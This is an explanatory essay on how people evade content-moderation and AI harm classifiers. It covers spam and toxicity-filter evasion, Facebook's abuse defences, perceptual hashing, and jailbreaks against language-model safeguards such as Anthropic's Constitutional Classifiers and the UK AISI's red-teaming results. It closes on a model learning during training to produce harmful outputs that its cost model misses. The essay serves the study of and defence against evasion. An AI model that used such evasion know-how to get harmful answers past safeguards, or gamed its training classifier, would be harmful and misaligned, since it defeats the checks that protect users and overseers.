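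People can also alter words to evade a filter that doesn't exist. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* covers more than 200,000 videos that retell films, from 96 YouTube channels. Most of these channels are also prominent on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, where moderation and state censorship overlap. Creators who publish the same video on both platforms may keep their altered captions on YouTube, regardless of its rules. Altered words are therefore evidence only of what their authors think the classifier does.

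### Early tests of toxicity classifiers

In 2017, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues at the University of Washington tried the same kinds of change on Perspective, a Google service that scored the toxicity of comments from 0 to 100%. Misspelling an insult, or putting a full stop in the middle of it, could lower a comment's score from above 80% to 20% or less. The service also made the opposite mistake, giving high scores to comments that said someone was *not* stupid.

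Tommi Gröndahl and colleagues at Aalto University tested seven hate-speech classifiers in 2018. They added typing errors, removed the spaces between words, and added the harmless word "love", a one-word version of the good-word attack on spam filters. Removing spaces and adding "love" worked especially well together on classifiers that take whole words as input. Without spaces, a hateful sentence becomes one long word that was not in the classifier's training data, so the only word it recognizes is "love".

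Classifiers that read individual letters were harder to evade. Training on altered comments also made evasion harder but did not prevent it. Even without an attacker, each classifier did well only on the kind of comments it had been trained on.

These systems are long out of date, but newer ones can also be evaded. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 12 rounds of automatic rewriting, an average of 80.3% of harmful Chinese-language posts got past seven leading language models with their meaning still recognizable. However, every post in the test descended from one that had already escaped a real platform's moderation.

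### The Facebook Immune System

A banned user who comes back under a new name is a different problem, and so is a criminal who takes over somebody else's account. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, describe how Facebook dealt with both in 2011, when its classifiers made 25 billion checks a day. They divide the contest into four phases:

1. Attack: the abuse is under way and Facebook hasn't noticed it.
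2. Detect: Facebook has noticed, but is still preparing a response.
3. Defense: the response works, and the attacker hasn't noticed.
4. Mutate: the attacker has noticed, and is working out what to change.

Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases, when the attacker does damage, and lengthen the last two, when the attacker wastes effort.

A fast response mattered more than it does in email because attackers use stolen accounts to steal more. In one phishing attack on Facebook, the attacker started with a few accounts and used them to send the owners' friends links to a fake login page. The attacker took over the account of anyone who entered a password there and used it to send more links. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour, and the volume fell as the owners got their accounts back.

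Stein and colleagues were willing to accept more errors to respond faster. They preferred a classifier with a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Attacks also change while engineers refine a classifier, so its training data becomes outdated.

To respond quickly, the system fed what it had just seen back into its classifiers through three loops:

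- Counters updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. They could show, for example, how often users had posted a link in the past hour.
- Programs that read the activity logs took 5 to 10 seconds and kept more complex records about each link and each IP address.
- A daily job over all activity worked out features such as how many different people had posted a link.

The slower loops were useful because attackers find it harder to adapt to features that combine a lot of data. Engineers could also write new features and load them without restarting the system.

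Stein and colleagues chose features by considering how hard each would be for attackers to change, as well as how much it improved accuracy. Phishers had at first sent messages with predictable subject lines. Once Facebook filtered these, they broke up the text with punctuation, HTML tags and pictures. Facebook then used IP addresses, users' spam reports and the odd formatting itself, which forced the attackers to send through botnets and proxy networks. Email spam followed a very similar sequence.

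To lengthen the third phase, Facebook hid its verdicts, for instance by letting a suspected phisher go on seeing messages that nobody else received.

User reports were among Facebook's best information, especially against malware on the account owner's own computer, where the IP address looks normal. Attackers could file false reports, so Facebook limited how many each person could make and tracked whose reports had been reliable. CAPTCHAs worked less well. The Koobface malware showed Facebook's CAPTCHA to the owner of the infected computer and displayed a warning that the machine would shut down unless they solved it. Many did, and Koobface passed about as often as people do.

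Facebook could also check its classifiers on live decisions. It classified the actions of a small random group of users as usual but did not act on the results. If it had labelled a friend request as unwanted, it could then see whether the recipient rejected the request. A mail provider that discards suspected spam can't find out whether the recipient would have wanted the message.

The broadcaster SBS reported that researchers had built an attack that got past the defence and collected private material from real users' accounts.

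### Features that attackers don't control

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later Facebook classifier for the abusive accounts that other systems miss. Attackers control how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. The classifier therefore collects over 20,000 features for each account, largely by summarizing the people, groups, devices and IP addresses connected to it. To forge one of these summaries, an attacker would have to change all the connected accounts.

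With so many features, the classifier needed more labelled accounts than people could check. Xu and colleagues first trained a neural network on nearly 300 million accounts with rough labels, mostly from user reports and simple rules. When they checked a sample, 90–95% of the labels were correct. They then trained a smaller model, which used what the network had learned, on 240,000 accounts that people had labelled. On the hardest accounts, with a threshold at which 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, the classifier caught 50% of the abusive ones. A version without the second stage caught 22%. A model that looked only at each account's own behaviour couldn't reach 95% precision at any threshold.

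Xu and colleagues estimate that the classifier reduced abusive accounts from 5.2% of active accounts to 3.8%. They measured the 3.8% by having people check 20,000 random accounts a day, then added back the accounts that only this classifier had caught to estimate the 5.2%. Before Facebook introduced the classifier, attackers had sometimes adapted to a new detection system within hours. Facebook had no such reports afterwards.

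The careful sampling makes the 3.8% fairly convincing, but the 5.2% is less convincing because it assumes that attackers would have created just as many accounts if Facebook had removed fewer. If attackers replace the accounts they lose, some of the 1.4-percentage-point difference consists of replacements they would not otherwise have created. The sampling also covered only one month, a short time for judging whether attackers had given up. All ten researchers listed Facebook as an affiliation.

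### Counting fake accounts

Facebook's parent company, Meta (2026), reports that it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. These counts are weak evidence of whether Meta is reducing the use of fake accounts. The count rose by 59%, but Meta's estimate of the fake share of daily users also rose, from 4% to 5%. If Facebook has about 3 billion users, 4% of them is 120 million, so Meta acts against several times as many fake accounts in a quarter as are in use at once. Accounts are easy to open, so a determined group can keep opening new ones, which raises the count.

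One large sweep can also account for most of an enforcement total. NTV's *Facebook ve Instagram'da 4 milyona yakın dolandırıcı hesaba müdahale* (2026) reports that Meta acted against more than 3.7 million accounts, pages and other items linked to scams in 2026, using information from the Singapore police. About 3.6 million of these came in July, and most were empty, unused pages that scammers could have taken over later. Removing them early may have been sensible, but they hadn't yet deceived anybody.

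Some groups return for political reasons. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes the removal of about 9,000 assets that a terrorist organisation was using to try to re-establish itself on the platform.

### Copies of known files

A platform can recognise a picture or video it has already banned without judging it again. It stores a hash, a short code calculated from the file, and compares the hash of each upload with its list. An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so saving the picture at a lower quality would defeat it. A perceptual hash is designed to change only a little when the picture looks nearly the same. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which dates from 2009, uses perceptual hashing to find known images of child sexual abuse.

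A simple perceptual hash works like this:

1. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 8 rows of 9 squares.
2. Compare each square with its neighbour on the right. Write 1 if it is brighter and 0 if not. This gives 64 digits.
3. Count how many digits differ from those of a banned picture, and report a match if the count is at or below a chosen limit.

Resizing or compressing the picture hardly affects which squares are brighter, so only a few digits change. Cropping it or adding a border can change many digits. Allowing more digits to differ catches more of these altered copies but also produces more false matches with unrelated pictures.

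Suppose every digit of an unrelated picture had an even chance of matching. The chance that it differs in at most t of 64 digits is then

P(false match) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, t)] / 2^64

where C(64, k) is the number of ways to choose which k digits differ. The table shows the result for three limits, and what it would mean for a platform that compares a billion harmless uploads with 1,000 banned pictures.

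| Digits allowed to differ | Chance of a false match for one pair | Harmless uploads wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 1 in 2 trillion | Probably none |
| 10 | About 1 in 100 million | About 10,000 |
| 16 | About 1 in 26,000 | About 38 million |

Allowing six more digits to differ multiplies the errors by almost 4,000. Real pictures produce more errors than this calculation predicts, because many share features such as a bright sky at the top or a face in the middle. Longer hashes reduce the errors, and PDQ, which Facebook made public in 2019, has 256 digits. Each altered copy that the platform adds to its list increases the errors, because a harmless picture then has one more entry it could match by accident.

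### The Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Matching could not detect the video at first because it was new. According to Facebook, fewer than 200 people watched it live, and nobody reported it until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The original had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

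By then people had copied it. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed 1.5 million copies, 1.2 million of which it blocked before anyone could see them. The other 300,000, one in five, got past the check at upload.

Facebook eventually found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video. It said that some people had worked together to edit the video to evade its systems, while others had changed it unintentionally, for instance by filming a television or computer screen with a phone. Only the deliberate edits were adversarial drift, but both kinds of copy look the same to the matching system, and Facebook had to catch both.

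It added versions to its list as it found them, and began matching the soundtrack as well. Matching the soundtrack was a good choice because filming a screen distorts the picture far more than the sound.

Guy Rosen, then a vice president at Facebook, explained a few days later why its classifiers hadn't detected the live broadcast. They had been trained on few similar videos, and making them more sensitive risked flagging thousands of streams of violent video games and overwhelming the reviewers who had to find the real attacks.

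Platforms still have the greatest advantage when detecting copies of a known file. They know what to look for, and someone who edits a video enough to avoid detection may spoil what they wanted to share. But a match shows only that two files are similar. Both a news programme's excerpt and a supporter's copy can match, and somebody has to decide whether the rule covers both.

### When people disagree about the label

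Most people agree on whether a message they receive is spam, but moderators often disagree about whether a post breaks the rules. In 2018 the three platforms that Gerrard studied prohibited posts that "promote" or "glorify" eating disorders, but didn't define either word. She argues that eating disorder communities also support people who face stigma elsewhere, and that posts about recovery appear beside posts that encourage the illness. Two careful reviewers could label the same profile differently, and a classifier trained on their decisions would learn that inconsistency.

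Facebook's anti-spam engineers found that people in one region might welcome a message that people in another considered an intrusion. Some unwanted friend requests came from real users who didn't know they were bothering anybody. Facebook had good results from explaining to these users how the site was meant to work, an approach that would make no sense against phishers.

The rules also change. A spam filter's old examples go out of date because spammers write new messages, but a moderation classifier's examples can become wrong immediately when the company decides to allow something it used to ban, even if users haven't adapted their behaviour.

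The people who evade moderation may be the ones it is supposed to protect. A rule against promoting eating disorders exists largely to protect people who have or might develop them, and some people with eating disorders evade it. A stricter classifier could catch more posts and still harm these people if it drives them to places that show no support message. With spam, the sender and the victim are different people, so a filter that blocks more spam and no legitimate mail is better.

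False alarms are also harder to correct in moderation than in spam filtering. Someone expecting a job offer can check the spam folder, but followers don't know to look for a post that a platform removed or hid. Creators who fear false alarms change their wording in advance, much as honest applicants in the strategic classification model pay for coaching.

Secrecy about the rules makes users' guesswork worse. Platforms say that publishing the criteria by which they promote or bury posts would help spammers. The digital rights group EFF replies that a good security system works even when its opponents understand it. That standard is hard for a classifier to meet because it has no secret key to fall back on. The 2004 spam game showed how easily someone who knows every weight can get past a simple classifier. But EFF is right that secrecy mostly hurts creators with one account, who can't risk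 learning the rules by experiment as spammers with many accounts do.

### Measuring what gets through

Counts of removed posts have the same problem as counts of removed accounts. Facebook therefore also estimates prevalence, the share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content / all views of content

Reviewers check a random sample of views to decide whether what the person saw broke the rules. Unlike a count of complaints, this method can find violations that moderation missed and nobody reported. It also gives more weight to posts that more people saw.

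The estimate is imprecise when violations are rare. Suppose the true prevalence is 5 views in 10,000, and the company samples 100,000 views. It should find about 50 violations, but chance alone could easily give anything from 36 to 64, so a real improvement of 10% would be impossible to distinguish from chance.

Reviewers' mistakes matter even more. If they wrongly mark 1 harmless view in 1,000 as a violation, they add about 100 false violations to the 50 real ones, and the estimate triples. So a small change in reviewer training can look like a change in the platform. This may have happened in late 2025, when Meta reported a rise in the prevalence of bullying and harassment. Meta attributed the rise largely to better training and new review procedures that had changed how reviewers labelled the samples, according to the trade site Social Media Today, but outsiders can't check that explanation.

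Coded posts, by contrast, lower the measured prevalence, because reviewers who don't know a community's signals will mark its posts as harmless. Reviewers are therefore most likely to miss the posts that best evade moderation.

Prevalence also weights all views equally. A threat that only its target sees counts once, while a crude joke with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times. An average over the whole platform can stay low even when speakers of one language or one group of teenagers see far more rule-breaking content than everyone else.

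### Meta's change of policy in 2025

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it had been removing too much content, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been mistakes. It loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Its automated systems would keep searching for serious violations such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less serious violations, Meta would mostly wait for a user to report a post, and it would require more confidence before removing anything.

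In spam-filtering terms, Meta had raised its estimate of the harm a false alarm does and moved its threshold. That should produce fewer false alarms and more misses.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says that weekly enforcement mistakes, or false alarms, in the United States had dropped by more than 75%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement, the share of its actions that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in the first half of 2026.

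Part of that drop in mistakes must come from Meta removing less. If Meta used to make 1,000 removals, 150 of them mistakes, cutting the mistakes by 75% leaves about 38. If precision is now 91%, those 38 are 9% of roughly 420 removals, so correct removals have fallen from 850 to about 380. The inputs cover different countries and periods, so this is only a rough illustration. But precision has risen much less than mistakes have fallen, and a large cut in removals is the simplest explanation.

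Social Media Today reached a similar view from the figures for the second quarter of 2025, which showed less action against hateful content and dangerous organizations. It called Meta's summary misleading because wrong removals can fall while harm increases.

The choice of denominator also affects how serious the remaining mistakes sound. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in one quarter. If the total was 200 billion, Meta could have wrongly removed almost 200 million items. For the last quarter of 2025, Meta says its rate of mistakes was steady except for the number of false positives, which rose by over 100%.

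It is harder to say whether more harm got through. Meta reports that the prevalence of violating content stayed much the same in the first half of 2026, which may mean that many of the removals it stopped making had prevented little harm. But reviewers judge sampled posts by the current rules, so a post that Meta banned in 2024 and allows in 2026 no longer counts as a violation. People could therefore be seeing more of what the old rules prohibited without any rise in reported prevalence.

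Meta already uses AI to enforce its rules and is beginning to use it to measure prevalence. This could allow much larger samples, which would reduce sampling error. But if the measuring system resembles the enforcing one, both may miss the same disguised posts, and the published figure would leave them out.

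## How well have AI harm classifiers held up against people trying to evade them?

AI companies train their language models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to answer anyway. Some companies therefore add harm classifiers as a second defence. The best classifiers now take much longer to evade than earlier safeguards did, at least on the few subjects they cover, but skilled testers still get past them.

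### What the classifier checks

A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer, or both. Checking the request saves computation because a blocked request never reaches the model, but a request can look harmless when the answer to it isn't. Checking the answer evaluates what the user would receive. However, chat services display an answer while the model is still generating it, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text, and if it stops the answer partway, the user has already seen the earlier part.

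Each of two classifiers can catch harmful exchanges that the other misses, but how many depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of harmful exchanges, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 10% do when they miss the same ones. Using two can also cause more false alarms. If each blocks 1% of harmless exchanges, together they could block up to 2%.

### Retraining on failures that people found

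Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of the retraining cycle on a language model's output. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harm that anyone can recognize. A language model added one sentence to a short story, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury to a character.

Researchers trained a classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked and retrained it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, a language model paraphrased those passages. In the third, the contractors used software to help them look for failures.

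After this retraining, the average time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 20 minutes to 44 without the software and from 13 minutes to 26 with it.

An ordinary test would not have shown this improvement. Of 100,033 passages that nobody had written to fool the classifier, 2,447 were injurious, and the classifier missed two of these before the retraining and two afterwards. Both versions also blocked about a quarter of the harmless passages. A mail filter with that many false alarms would be useless, but here a false alarm did little harm because the language model could write another sentence. People who compared filtered with unfiltered stories rated them about equally good.

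The passages that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well against the earlier ones, so retraining mostly left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones. The failures the contractors found later also tended to be borderline cases, but the researchers found more blatant ones when they attacked the classifier themselves. The doubled times therefore show how much harder the job became for the contractors, and a more skilled attacker might have been slowed less.

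### Finding rare harms in live traffic

Ziegler and colleagues paid people to produce failures, whereas OpenAI looked for harmful text in what its customers were already sending. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, which can check both requests and answers for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment.

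Most of these harms are rare. In a sample of users' requests, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Labellers would have to read almost 600,000 random requests to find 100 examples of hateful threats.

OpenAI therefore used the current classifier to choose what people should label next. It took some items at random, some that the classifier scored as probably harmful, and some whose scores were most uncertain. In an experiment, about 40% of the items chosen this way were harmful in some respect, compared with 3.4% of random ones. For hateful threats, the share was 0.67%, compared with 0.03%.

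This works well for finding more of what the classifier already partly recognizes. It is less useful against evasion, because a harmful item that evades the classifier gets a low score, so only the random sample is likely to include it. Markov and colleagues also had staff attack each new version before release, and wrote extra training examples to fix the weaknesses they found. They acknowledged that the classifier did not handle typing errors and deliberately altered text well. Researchers had found the same weakness in toxicity classifiers several years earlier.

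Some of its errors were false alarms. One version scored the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. A naive Bayes filter would give the phrase a high weight for the same reason.

### Learning an attack from one example

A developer that can't prevent every jailbreak can try to block each new one quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a classifier could learn from a single example of a jailbreak. They noted that people had publicly broken some of the best new defences within hours of their release.

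They used six known kinds of jailbreak against three language models, each with a classifier that checked requests. For each kind, the procedure went like this:

1. Take one successful attack.
2. Have another language model write about 1,000 attacks in the same style, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. Retrain the classifier on these and on harmless requests.
4. Adjust its threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.

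Attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than 1/240 as often. Variants that the classifier hadn't trained on, meant to imitate attackers adapting to the new version, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Attacks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time on average without them and about 1.3% of the time with them.

Li and Vorobeychik had used a similar idea for spam, generating disguises instead of waiting for spammers to send them. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, start from an attack that somebody has already used. Their results assume that the developer learns of that attack, and in the experiment a separate classifier always supplied the verdict. They also chose the variants themselves, before anyone had seen the retrained classifier, so an attacker who studied it might do better.

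Whether a quick repair is enough depends on how much harm an attacker can do before it is made. Peng and colleagues think quick repair suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where the attacker needs a long series of answers. Retraining the next day is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was most worried about universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that make a model answer many different forbidden requests. An untrained person trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions, and a universal jailbreak could get the model to give all of them.

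*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's defence, which is named after its "constitution", a list of written rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. A language model follows the rules to write examples of allowed and blocked requests and answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples, or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers train on this synthetic text and on harmless requests from contractors.

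Writing the training data this way, rather than collecting it from users, lets the developer cover a new danger by changing the rules, without waiting for somebody to attempt it. It also gives attackers little chance to poison the data, because none of the harmless examples come from live traffic.

One classifier checks the request. A second checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the score passes a threshold.

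Anthropic reported three main tests, which are easy to confuse because they covered different versions of the system.

| | Paid red-teaming of a prototype | Automated test of a later version | Public test, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts | 339 people |
| Effort | Over 3,000 hours | – | About 3,700 hours |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One universal jailbreak |
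| Cost to users | About 44% of traffic refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals, 23.7% more computing | Not reported |

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In the first test, participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their 113 reports showed the model answering all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant got the model to answer six.

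The prototype of Constitutional Classifiers that people attacked for 3,000 hours refused almost half of all requests on Claude's website, too many for practical use. A later version added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations (0.38%), too few to distinguish from chance. The people who attacked the prototype never attacked this version, so the 3,000 hours of attacks and the 0.38% increase in refusals are results from two different systems.

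Participants in the public test tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline.

The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, so people could keep working on the same target. They could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker without scientific training would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. But the prizes were modest, and someone with a more valuable use for a jailbreak had little reason to submit it.

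### Checking the whole exchange

In further testing, Anthropic found that people could still evade this design because neither of its two classifiers judged the answer together with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer in the context of the request, which took 50% more compute to run.

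They cut the cost by adding a cheaper classifier in front. It screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the expensive classifier. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share f of the traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + f · c₂

In their first version of this arrangement, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the second classifier's compute, c₂, is set to 1, the average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage used more than three quarters of that.

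In the final version, the first stage added almost no computation. It used a linear probe. Much as a spam filter adds up word weights, the probe adds up weighted numbers that the language model already computes to write its answer. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the next stage, so the average computation fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of its previous level. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

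The first stage can afford many false alarms, because the second stage gets to correct them. It can't afford many misses, because a harmful exchange that it fails to pass on never reaches the second stage. For the exchanges it does pass on, the final score combines the two:

score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe and the classifier helped because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic also argues that the numbers inside a model are harder to manipulate than its text. This is plausible, and Facebook chose account features for a similar reason, but the experiment that compared the probe with other classifiers used about 7,000 old attacks from people who had not been trying to beat the probe.

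People attacked the complete system, and the table compares it with the earlier designs. An attack counts as a "high-risk" failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 attempts | Relative computing cost | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
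| Separate classifiers, as in 2025 | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Whole exchange, two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large and easy to believe. The improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few failures. If the final version were as easy to beat as the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also used different guarded models, and the questions and prizes changed between some of them.

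Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. No one in the paid program found an attack that made the previous, two-stage version answer every question as fully as an unguarded model would. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for that version, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which had added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. When Cunningham and colleagues retested the older design with new training and thresholds, it refused 0.073% of live traffic. By that comparison, refusals fell by about a third. Two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

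Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own product. It wrote the rules, chose the forbidden questions, set the standard for success and decided what to publish. It has been fairly open about the results, including the universal jailbreaks, but a developer's own tests aren't enough to establish how its system compares with others.

### Tests by the UK government

An adaptive evaluation tests a defence against attackers who know how it works and adjust to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that published defences against jailbreaks failed under stronger adaptive evaluations.

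The longest series of outside tests comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks AI systems and reports the weaknesses to their developers. In May 2024 it published tests of five leading chatbots. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that four of the most widely used were highly vulnerable even to basic jailbreak attempts.

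By the end of 2025, some systems had become much harder to break. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, of two models released six months apart, the second took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gives the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours.

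The improvement was uneven. Davies reports that it took about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes to get other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and Davies attributes the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It says in its review of 2025 that its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation matters because the earlier results counted hours of expert work, which a program can repeat without an expert.

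That spring, the institute's red team also got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is longer than the ten minutes many older safeguards lasted, but still less than a working day for a small team. The team was unusually experienced, and most people who want such advice would need longer.

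Classifiers offer little protection for open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model can check every exchange, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. In October 2026, AISI found this effective for open-weight models of proteins, but warned that further training by the user might undo the protection.

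### One miss in a thousand

Suppose a spam filter and an AI harm classifier both miss 0.1% of harmful items. If spammers send a billion messages, the filter lets a million through, which is a minor nuisance when spread over hundreds of millions of inboxes.

For the harm classifier, the number to worry about may be the chance that one determined person succeeds at least once. If the miss rate is m and the person makes n independent attempts, that chance is

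P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − m)^n

With m at 0.1% and n at 1,000, it is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The table shows other combinations.

| Miss rate | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To limit someone who makes 1,000 attempts to a 1% chance of success, the classifier could miss only about 1 in 100,000 attempts.

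Real attempts aren't independent, which can raise or lower the attacker's chance of success. Suppose an attacker has one idea and sends 1,000 slightly different versions of it. The classifier may flag all of them or none. If one idea in 1,000 always works and the rest never do, the average miss rate is still 0.1%, but this attacker has only a 0.1% chance of success, however many versions they send.

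Attackers who learn from each result, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer did, do better than the formula predicts. After seven hours on one system, an expert's attempts are much more likely to succeed than their first ones.

People can also share the methods they find. Anthropic's tests of its final version found one high-risk failure in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, a person making 1,000 attempts would have a 0.5% chance of finding a failure, and 100 such people would have about a 40% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If one of them publishes the method, the classifier's miss rate for anyone using it could be close to 100% until the developer responds.

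### Bans, monitoring and narrow scope

A developer can limit an attacker's attempts by banning accounts. Suppose it closes an account after ten blocked requests, and its classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests. Each account then gives the attacker about a 1% chance of success, and 100 accounts give about a 63% chance. Bans help only if accounts are hard to get, as is true of a mail provider's rate limit on probes.

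Bans also affect honest users. If 0.05% of requests are wrongly refused, someone who makes 20 requests a day would get three or four refusals a year. A chemist's rate might be ten times higher because the classifier is designed to detect dangerous chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. At that rate, the chemist would have ten requests blocked in about 100 days. To avoid banning such users, a developer would need to review their cases or count only refusals that come close together.

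Monitoring helps most when an attacker needs a long series of answers. If the attacker needs only one, the developer can close the account only after the attacker has it. Suppose instead that the attacker needs ten, and after each one the developer has a 20% chance of noticing and closing the account. The chance of getting all ten is then 0.8^9, or about 13%.

Sharma and colleagues make a similar argument about scientific processes with many steps. Their most successful participant got six detailed answers out of ten, so they assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a ten-step process requires a detailed answer at every step, the chance of getting them all is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present their model as an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and equally hard. A universal jailbreak would violate the independence assumption, because someone who gets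 one detailed answer with it can probably get the other nine.

The developer can also lower the miss rate itself by covering fewer subjects. Suppose 1% of requests concern the sciences relevant to chemical and biological weapons. A classifier that wrongly refuses 5% of those requests wrongly refuses only 0.05% of all requests. If it were equally strict about everything, it would wrongly refuse 5% of all requests, and users would probably complain or leave. By covering only these subjects, the developer can set a much stricter threshold where a miss would do the most harm. Researchers and students in those subjects face nearly all of the false alarms. Other subjects keep weaker protection, which may help explain the gap between the five hours and the ten minutes that Davies reported.

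## What happens when the adversary is the model being trained?

The classifiers in the previous section guard a model after training. A developer can also use a harm classifier during training to penalize harmful outputs, and the model may then learn to produce harmful outputs that the classifier misses.

### Training under a cost limit

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is usually a reward model, which has learned from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer.

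If a single score covers both helpfulness and harm, an answer can be helpful enough to make up for being harmful. Developers can instead train a separate cost model and set a limit on the average cost. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) states the problem as

maximise average reward, subject to average cost ≤ limit

To solve it, the training program combines the two scores into one:

reward − λ · (cost − limit)

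The multiplier λ sets how heavily cost counts. It rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. *IR³* (2026), which uses the same method to limit a different kind of bad behaviour, compares λ to a thermostat. One common update rule is

ln λ(new) = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed. If λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 2 above the limit, λ rises to about 1.08.

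A limit on the average cost allows some harmful answers. Suppose a positive cost means harmful and the limit is −3. Ninety answers with a cost of −5 and ten with a cost of +10 average −3.5, which is within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes stricter versions, including one that requires the limit to hold with high confidence and one that constrains the whole distribution of costs. These still rely on the cost model's scores, so they don't help when it scores a harmful answer as harmless.

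### Why optimisation favours misses

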